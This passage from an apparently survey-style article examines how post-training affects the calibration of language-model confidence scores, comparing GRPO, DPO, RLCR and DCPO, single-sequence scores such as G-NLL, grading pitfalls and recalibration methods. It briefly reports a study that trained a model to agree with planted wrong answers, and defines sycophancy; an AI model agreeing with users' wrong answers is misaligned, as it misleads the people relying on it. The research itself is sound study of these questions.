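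Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reinforcement learning worsens it. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions and included the self-check, so the 0.034 may not carry over to new tasks. The DPO version was also unlikely to do well on the open-ended tasks, because the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, and a model can learn from such pairs to give an answer but not to give a correct one.

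### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Developers of reasoning models often train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first measured calibration on the 2023 and 2024 AMC, an American mathematics competition. Every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3. They then trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with methods meant to improve calibration. The table gives averages over five sets of problems.

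| Training | Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Number the model states | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Number the model states | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Number the model states | 60.8% | 0.128 |

As in the previous experiment, GRPO lowered the ECE of the token-based score. Accuracy rose by 11 points and the ECE fell by only 6, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points if the model was overconfident throughout. The AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, which higher accuracy doesn't explain.

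Ma, Wen and colleagues conclude that overconfidence grew, but some of their evidence is weak. They report that the calibration error among overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That is more than the total ECE of 0.248, which is possible only if they left the other groups out of the average. The average could then rise because the milder cases had dropped out. They also plot a rise in average confidence from about 0.88 to 0.98 on problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition. With the reported accuracy of 42.5 percent, a confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55. The reported ECE is 0.370, so the plot and the table must use different scores.

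They also offer a proof that without a penalty, the best solution gives one correct output a probability of one. This is too strong, because if several outputs are correct, any division of the probability among them earns the full reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the weaker claim that such training can put much of the probability on a single output, which is enough to make the probability misleading as a confidence score. In the example with A and B, a model without a penalty would always answer A, though it might word the answer in many ways.

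RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

In the example, answering A and stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while answering A and stating 1 earns 0.20. The model can therefore give its best answer and still report the right probability. In the experiment, though, accuracy was about 4 points lower than with GRPO.

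Ma, Wen and colleagues blame a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. Training for accuracy moves probability toward outputs that tend to be right. Those outputs also tend to have higher confidence, so training raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. They hold accuracy fixed when analyzing calibration, so their proof doesn't account for how higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

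Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the solution tokens for correctness and separately penalises the confidence tokens in proportion to the stated confidence's distance from a target. The target combines the correctness of that solution with the average correctness of all the solutions sampled for the same problem. DCPO kept the accuracy of GRPO and had an ECE of 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that sampling a written number adds noise to training, and reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code with its method, CREDO. Neither DCPO nor RLCR aims to fix the token probabilities, so a developer who reads the log probabilities of a DCPO model would still get a score that training has shaped for accuracy alone.

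### More confidence in its own answers

An assistant's training also teaches it to distinguish its own messages from the user's, and this affects the confidence it assigns to an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open assistants MMLU questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the assistant's message in one version and in the user's message in the other. They tested all four options for each question and measured confidence in three ways.

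| How the model gives its confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| A percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The effect was small, about 2 points, when Llama 3.1 70B stated its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose probability of "true" was 7.6 points higher for its own answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers.

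Some of this confidence might be reasonable in ordinary use, because the model normally chose the answer in the assistant's message, and its chosen answers are right more often than the other options. The MMLU test removed that connection by placing every option in the assistant's message. But the effect also appeared in tasks without listed options. On GSM8K word problems, the probability of "true" was 19.5 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the ECE was 0.142 higher.

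Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. This needs no training, but it removes only part of the problem. The confidence scores for a question's four options should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198 and 315 percent when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135 and 243 percent when they were presented as the user's.

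### Where calibration survives or returns

Some post-trained models remain well calibrated on some tasks. Among the released models that Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four labelling tasks, while Gemma 3 4B's was between 0.154 and 0.357. On the open-ended tasks, where the score came from the self-check, GLM-4's ECE was at least 0.137. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93 percent of them were right, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

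A bad reward does not always measurably harm calibration either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38), so the collapse in the title did not occur. The training was short and used a penalty weight of 0.1, and the model had not always agreed with the planted answers beforehand. The test questions also contained no planted answers, so they could only reveal harm that carried over to prompts without them.

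The effect of reward training on confidence scores can depend on when the score is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, one from rewards for correct answers, and one from the stronger model's token probabilities on attempts by the model being trained, a method called on-policy distillation. Their score measures how sharply the model concentrates its probability at each token. Before any reasoning, the reward-trained version's score had an AUROC of 0.320 for predicting which problems it would solve, compared with 0.594 for the starting model. A value this far below 0.5 means that the model started out more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

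After the reasoning, the order reversed. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the 10 percent with the highest average score. This raised the reward-trained version's accuracy to 62.8 percent, from 57.4 percent with an ordinary vote, but lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two. More than half of the gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards simply destroy the information in the probabilities.

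Further training can also restore calibration, as supervised fine-tuning did for Qwen3-4B. Its effect on accuracy depends on the solutions used for training. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned that model on the standard solutions to GSM8K, its accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6 percent.

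Log loss alone is not always enough to restore calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) started with a DPO-trained model that had an ECE of 0.195 on a multiple-choice task. Fine-tuning with both a supervised loss and a direct penalty on calibration error lowered the ECE to 0.024. Accuracy reached 90 percent with the supervised loss alone, but calibration stayed poor. The calibration penalty alone brought the ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

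## Can a miscalibrated probability still tell right answers from wrong ones?

Overconfident scores can still rank right answers above wrong ones. The probability of a single output does this well, and for short factual answers it often matches methods that sample ten answers and compare their meanings.

### Why a wrong scale does not affect the ranking

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the AUROC as a count of pairs. With scores $s_i$ for the $n_c$ correct answers and $s_j$ for the $n_w$ wrong ones, and leaving ties aside, it is

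$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. The formula uses the scores only to compare them. If a function $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(s_i) > f(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. Applying $f$ to every score therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged, whatever it does to the ECE.

In an ideal case, the reward training described in the previous section acts like such a function. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a calibrated base model gives its preferred answer a probability of $p$. That answer gets an average reward of $p$ and the other gets $1-p$, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$. The preferred answer's probability after training rises with $p$, as this table shows for β = 0.1.

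| Before training (calibrated) | After training |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 |

The trained model is badly overconfident but ranks its answers exactly as the base model did. Rounding the scores to two decimals would lose part of the ranking, because the last two would both become 1.00. Real training preserves the ranking less exactly. The AUROC barely moved in the GRPO experiment by Xie and colleagues, but it fell by about 0.05 in the one by Ma, Wen and colleagues.

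The same property lets researchers compare scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that ECE values are less comparable than AUROC values across sampling-based methods for this reason.

However, the function must be the same for every answer. Length normalisation takes a different root of the product of token probabilities for each answer length, so it can change the order of the answers.

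### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using two prompt wordings and almost 600,000 prompts. It took the probability of the letter the model chose as the confidence score. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not noticeably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). But the more accurate models' probabilities did tend to be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy.

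| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Plaut and colleagues expect more capable models to rank their answers better but not to be better calibrated. The evidence for the first prediction is stronger. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true one from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration may well improve too. Mixtral also shows that a fairly accurate model can rank its answers poorly. Ranking varied by dataset as well, with an average AUROC of 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but 0.579 on WinoGrande, whose sentences contain deliberately tricky pronouns and gaps.

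A good ranking is enough to decide when a model should decline to answer. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus two for a wrong answer, and chose each model's threshold for answering from only 20 labelled questions. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost one point instead of two, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points, because answering is then worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, as a strong model's answers usually are.

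These models chose a letter without reasoning first. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) still uses the probability of the chosen option as its main baseline for nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, and describes that baseline as strong.

### The argument for a single sequence

Most researchers who estimate uncertainty for free-form answers, which have many tokens, sample several outputs. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that one output is enough. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Two such rules are the log loss and the zero-one score, which is 0 if the actual outcome had the highest forecast probability and 1 otherwise.

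They then define a model's uncertainty as the penalty it should expect if outcomes come from its own distribution. Under the log loss, this is the entropy over outputs. Under the zero-one score, with $y^*$ for the model's most probable output, it is

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}[y \neq y^*] = 1 - P(y^* \mid x).$$

So the uncertainty is one minus the probability of the most likely sequence. The full derivation has a second term, for doubt about whether training found the right model. Estimating this term would require averaging over every other model the training data might have produced. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as does most work in the field.

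Two steps make the measure practical. Taking $-\ln P(y^* \mid x)$ instead of $1 - P(y^* \mid x)$ avoids tiny numbers and preserves the order. Finding $y^*$ exactly is not feasible, so they replace it with the greedy output:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood) is the negative logarithm of the plain product of token probabilities, and it requires no model computation beyond generating the answer. In the Illinois example, the most probable output is "Chicago", at 0.27, so the exact uncertainty is 0.73. Greedy decoding instead produces the full sentence about Springfield, at 0.17, which gives an estimate of 0.83.

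The zero-one score is an unusual starting point because it gives a forecast of 0.51 for the right answer the same score as a forecast of 0.99, so nobody could use it to train calibrated probabilities. Here it only determines which feature of an existing distribution to report. The derivation shows that G-NLL is as legitimate a summary as entropy, but only experiments can show whether it predicts mistakes.

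Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the maximum log probability is easier to estimate than the entropy. If outputs within 0.5 of that maximum hold 20 percent of the total probability, 15 samples from the model are enough to find one of them with 95 percent certainty. Guaranteeing an entropy estimate to within 0.5 with the same certainty takes about 2,950 samples if log probabilities range over 20 units. Both numbers are upper limits, and far fewer samples would usually be enough. The advantage also shrinks for long texts, where the most probable outputs hold very little of the total probability.

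### The experiments

Aichberger and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B on trivia questions, arithmetic word problems and questions from Google searches. The models answered in either a short phrase or a full sentence. The competing measures used ten samples per question, at a temperature tuned on separate questions. The best of these measures on average was the version of semantic entropy that only counts how many samples share each meaning.

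Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721 and this version of semantic entropy had 0.707. G-NLL had the highest average in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method, and its lead over the best sampling measure was statistically significant in five. The table averages the published figures over the six models. Its last column uses the same greedy output but divides its log probability by its length.

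| Answers | Grading | Semantic entropy, ten samples | G-NLL | G-NLL, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Short phrase | Language model | 0.709 | 0.720 | 0.713 |
| Full sentence | Language model | 0.606 | 0.617 | 0.547 |

Which method does better depends on the dataset. On trivia questions, G-NLL averaged 0.725 and semantic entropy 0.692. On the search questions, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.671 against 0.669. One greedy output seems to do about as well as ten samples, with roughly a tenth of the computation.

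A better search for the most likely sequence doesn't always help, though the theory implies it should if that sequence's probability is the right measure. Beam search helped a little on trivia questions in one test. But when Aichberger and colleagues used a beam width of five throughout, the AUROC for full sentences fell for all six models, from an average of 0.617 to 0.572. These two figures aren't a clean comparison, because beam search also changes the answers being graded. Still, Stahlberg and Byrne's empty translations give a reason to doubt that the true maximum is always the better score, and greedy decoding may work partly because it misses that maximum.

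### The case against length normalisation

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length lowered AUROC by about 0.01 for short phrases and 0.07 for full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to the dilution described earlier, in which averaging hides the few improbable tokens. But the product and the geometric mean rank answers of equal length in the same order, so the harm must come from comparing answers of different lengths.

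The year in the earlier 20-token answer has a probability of 0.30, while the key token in a second, 4-token answer has a probability of 0.60. Every other token in both answers has a probability of 0.99.

| Answer | Probability of the key token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 20 tokens | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The model gives the fact in the longer answer a lower probability. The product ranks the two answers correctly, but the geometric mean reverses them because the doubtful token has a quarter of the weight in the shorter answer's score and only a twentieth in the longer one's. This helps explain why the plain product was the best simple summary in the *TRACE* comparison. The product also does better when longer answers are more often wrong, because it tends to score them lower even when no single token is doubtful.

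This is consistent with studies in which normalised scores have a lower calibration error, because the ECE depends on how close the scores are to the actual accuracy. A solution of 100 tokens at 0.97 each has a product of 0.05 and a geometric mean of 0.97. If such solutions are right 95 percent of the time, the product is off by 0.90 and the geometric mean by 0.02, regardless of which score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues found that scores over the full text of a solution often had a low ECE, but they compared only averages of token probabilities, not the plain product.

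Length normalisation can worsen calibration when a model is usually wrong. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on short answers, comparing sequence probability with perplexity, its length-normalised version. The two ranked the answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.618 and 0.628, but ECE was 0.290 for sequence probability and 0.642 for perplexity. The error was higher for perplexity because normalisation raised the scores, although the model got most questions wrong.

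### Looking only at the first token

If the key token matters most, a short factual answer may reveal its uncertainty at the very start. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable candidates for the first token of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They rescale the probabilities to sum to one, compute the entropy $H$, and use the score

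$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. In the Illinois example, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, so the score is 0.78. Dividing the entropy by $\ln 3$ instead of $\ln 100$ would make the score 0.06. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the AUROC, because the divisor is the same for every question, but it changes the score so much that 0.78 means little by itself.

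The test used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two factual datasets. The comparison score was the share of ten sampled answers that meant the same thing as the greedy answer.

| Dataset | Model | Agreement among ten samples | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.775 | 0.842 |
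| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.741 | 0.772 |

The first-token score averaged 0.820 and agreement 0.793. Only three of the six differences were significant (Mistral's on PopQA and both of Qwen's), so Gabriel and Wang say their score matches agreement rather than beats it. Part of the gap may arise because ten samples allow only 11 levels of agreement, so many answers tie.

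Gabriel and Wang also suggest that the first token captures most of what agreement measures. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average. That gain is nearly as large as the first token's lead of 0.027, so the samples do seem to add information. The study didn't include sequence probability, so it doesn't show whether the first token is better or worse than G-NLL. It also covers only short answers, and in a sentence that begins "The capital is", the first token would mostly reflect a choice of wording.

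### Mistakes the model makes with certainty

The derivation of G-NLL takes its outcomes from the model, not from the world, so $1 - P(y^* \mid x)$ is the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the most likely string. If a model wrongly answered "Chicago" with a probability of 0.99, its G-NLL would be 0.01, among the lowest in any dataset. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, particularly if the training data is consistently inaccurate.

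Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly, so inaccurate data isn't the only cause. The wrong answers studied in *HACK* came from differently worded prompts, on questions the models had already answered correctly in six out of six attempts. About 20 percent of these wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Rewording the prompt again doesn't reliably expose the confident errors. Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors on one dataset overlapped by 26 percent between two sets of prompts, compared with 5 percent for errors picked at random. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations detected more confident errors than methods based on certainty did, so the activations may contain relevant information that the output probabilities don't.

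Differences in wording cause the opposite failure. In the earlier example about France, G-NLL would count the split among the three wordings of "Paris" as uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues mention a version that would fix this by applying the zero-one score to meanings instead of strings, which gives one minus the semantic confidence. They leave it for future work because it requires several samples, and G-NLL's main advantage is that it needs only one. The meaning-based version would still miss errors that a model makes consistently.

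### How the grading can decide the winner

In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, the AUROC of G-NLL for short phrases was 0.826 with one grading method and 0.720 with the other. The answers and their G-NLL scores were the same, and only the "right" and "wrong" labels differed.

Some grading errors are harmless for comparisons. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show what happens if each label flips at random with probability $q$. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

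$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2q)\,\text{AUROC} + q.$$

Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 and one of 0.70 to 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better method still scores higher.

If a probability's error varies from answer to answer, it can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern with answer length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Many studies grade an answer by its word overlap with a reference, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. If the reference is "Springfield", the answer "Springfield" scores 1. "The capital is Springfield" scores 0.4, because three of its four words are missing from the reference, and with the common threshold of 0.5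 it counts as wrong. The product of token probabilities also tends to be lower for the longer answer, so it appears to have detected an error even though the answer is correct.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores under seven grading methods, on four models and four datasets. When answers were graded by word overlap, simply counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty scores. When language models did the grading, token count came last. People also labelled 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with those labels best. Word overlap's bias towards scores that depend on answer length may have inflated G-NLL's lead over semantic entropy, which was 0.019 under that grading method. But G-NLL still led by 0.011 when a language model graded the same short answers, so word overlap doesn't explain the whole advantage.

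Using a single language model as the grader only partly solves the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues, from the research group that developed G-NLL, found that a method's measured AUROC on one dataset could vary between graders with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. That is larger than the average lead of either G-NLL or the first-token score. Averaging over four graders roughly halved the variation.

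They also measured how often a researcher could put a favoured method among the top three by choosing the grading method to suit it.

| Score | In the top three, average of several graders | In the top three, most favourable grading |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
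| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

With the fairer grading, G-NLL did better than perplexity and plain semantic entropy, but only slightly better than answer length. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation hurts in nearly all settings, yet in this table length-normalised semantic entropy is the best of the six. They base that conclusion on a wider set of tasks, including some with exact grading, such as writing programs that must pass automatic tests. G-NLL did well on the programming tasks, but no score was best on every kind of task.

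## Can recalibration turn these probabilities into usable confidence?

When a score ranks answers well but doesn't match how often they are right, a developer can correct it by marking some of the model's answers as right or wrong, then fitting a function that maps each raw score to the accuracy observed at that score. This recalibration can work very well for the same model on the same kind of question, but it can work badly for other models or other kinds of question.

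### Three ways to fit the correction

Temperature scaling divides all the model's token scores by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$P_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Temperature scaling uses the same operation as temperature in sampling, but it changes the reported confidence instead of the text. The developer picks the temperature $\tau$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled answers. A $\tau$ above 1 lowers the confidence.

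Platt scaling has two constants, $a$ and $b$, and applies them to the log odds of the score $s$:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With two options, setting $a = 1/\tau$ and $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling. The extra constant $b$ can raise or lower all the scores together.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower confidence. With $c_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimises

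$$\sum_i \big(f(s_i) - c_i\big)^2.$$

Isotonic regression starts with the accuracy of the answers at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower accuracy than the score before it, the method merges the two groups of answers and assigns both scores their joint accuracy.

Suppose a model has answered 50 yes-or-no questions, with four different scores.

| Raw score | Answers | Right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
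|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 10 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With a separate bin for each distinct score, the raw ECE is 0.35. Temperature scaling lowers it to 0.14 at the best temperature, 5.8. It can't do better because, with two options, no temperature brings the chosen option's probability below 0.5. Platt scaling, with $a = 0.65$ and $b = -1.75$, lowers the ECE to 0.06. Isotonic regression merges the first two rows and lowers it to zero on the answers used to fit it. It would have some error on new answers, and because it is the most flexible of the three methods, it is also the most likely to fit noise in a small sample.

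Four of the 20 answers with a score of 0.99 are wrong, and every recalibration method gives them the same confidence as the 16 right ones. Recalibration can show that answers with this score are right 80 percent of the time, but it can't identify the four mistakes because it uses only the score. Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options, since it also uses the probabilities of the other options. At $\tau = 2$, a top probability of 0.60 becomes 0.55 if there is one other option at 0.40, and 0.38 if there are four others at 0.10 each.

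### Tests on mathematics answers

Ma and colleagues tried these methods on arithmetic word problems, where the answer-token probabilities were close to one for both right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression fitted on 919 labelled questions cut the ECE on 400 new ones from 0.622 to 0.064. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.091.

The Brier score gives a less impressive picture. The last column again gives the result for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

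| Model and dataset | Brier, raw | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.606 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Llama's recalibrated scores are slightly better than a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy, and Qwen's are no better. Most of the improvement from recalibration therefore comes from learning how often the model is right overall, rather than which of its answers are more likely to be right.

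Recalibration can even reverse the ranking of answers by confidence. When Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the true-or-false self-check, the fitted slope $a$ for Qwen3 4B on SVAMP was −0.30, so the more certain the model was that an answer was true, the lower its recalibrated confidence. The negative slope probably reflects a handful of wrong answers in the labelled data, since the model got about 94 percent of these questions right.

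Fifty labelled examples were enough to greatly improve the answer-token scores of Llama 3.1 8B. Recalibration needed fewer examples on the hard dataset than on the easy ones, because a small random sample of easy questions contains few mistakes. At Llama's accuracy on GSMHard, 50 answers would include about 33 wrong ones, compared with about 9 on GSM8K. Qwen3 8B was right on 97.2 percent of SVAMP questions, so a sample of 50 answers would contain no mistakes about a quarter of the time, leaving the fit with no evidence of overconfidence. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers. The fit would then have to give these answers less weight, or the resulting confidence would be too low.

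### Why a correction often fails elsewhere

Ma and colleagues also fitted isotonic regression on one model and dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The last column shows the ECE when the correction was fitted and tested on the same model and dataset.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE after | ECE with own correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
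| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

The difference in accuracy explains the first two rows. Llama is right on 82 percent of GSM8K questions and 35 percent of GSMHard questions, with raw scores near one on both. A correction fitted on GSM8K lowers the GSMHard scores to roughly 0.76, which reduces the ECE by 0.209 but leaves the confidence at about twice the accuracy. A correction fitted on GSMHard, where answers with scores near one are usually wrong, lowers the average confidence on GSM8K to about 0.47 and raises the ECE by 0.189. The GSM8K correction helps on GSMHard only because the raw scores there were so high that any reduction was an improvement.

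In the fifth row, the ECE rose by 0.458 because Qwen's and Llama's scores are distributed differently. Accuracy can't explain the rise, since both models are usually right on GSM8K. Almost all of Qwen's scores were indistinguishable from one, so a score even slightly lower was rare and probably a sign that the answer was wrong. Llama's scores were less extreme, and the correction treated its ordinary scores like Qwen's rare low ones. The published ECE and Brier score are what one would get if the correction had given nearly every Llama answer a confidence of 0.20, though 82 percent of the answers were right.

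The same transfer did even worse with temperature scaling. The ECE rose to 0.824, which is exactly Llama's accuracy, so Llama's confidence must have dropped to about zero. The best temperature was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama, and that difference matters a lot. Suppose 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary each have a probability of one in ten billion, which adds up to a thousandth of a percent, and the top token has the rest. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the top token's probability to 0.76, and a temperature of 3.90 lowers it to 0.004.

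In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. They fitted a temperature for each of four post-trained models, either on questions like those in the test or on a general collection of instructions and answers.

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, fitted on similar questions | ECE, fitted on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
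| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted on general data was worse than no temperature scaling for two of the four models. Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model to spread its probability more evenly. Fine-tuning on general data gave a lower ECE than the temperature did for three of the models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent.

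To recalibrate, a developer needs labelled answers from the same model to questions of similar difficulty, and has to check the correction again when the model or the difficulty of the questions changes. If the mix of easy and hard questions shifts from week to week, a correction that was right on average can become wrong even if the model stays the same.

### Dividing by the permitted answers

When only a few answers are allowed, one correction needs no labelled examples. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the list of permitted answers, the renormalised score for an answer $y$ is

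$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}.$$

Renormalising the probabilities of the listed answers so that they sum to 1 removes the effect of probability that went to text outside the list. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.50 and "No" 0.01 on one question, with the rest going to openings such as "The answer". On another, it gives "Yes" 0.70 and "No" 0.30. The raw probability of "Yes" is higher on the second question, though the ratio of "Yes" to "No" is much higher on the first. Renormalising raises "Yes" to 0.98 on the first question and leaves it at 0.70 on the second.

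Xie and colleagues compared the AUROC of raw and renormalised scores. The table shows the results for the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ and the average over all four of their labelling tasks.

| Model | BoolQ, raw | BoolQ, renormalised | Four tasks, raw | Four tasks, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.457 | 0.788 | 0.510 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.461 | 0.747 | 0.537 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.736 | 0.817 | 0.741 | 0.795 |
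| Qwen3 30B | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.798 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.822 | 0.824 |

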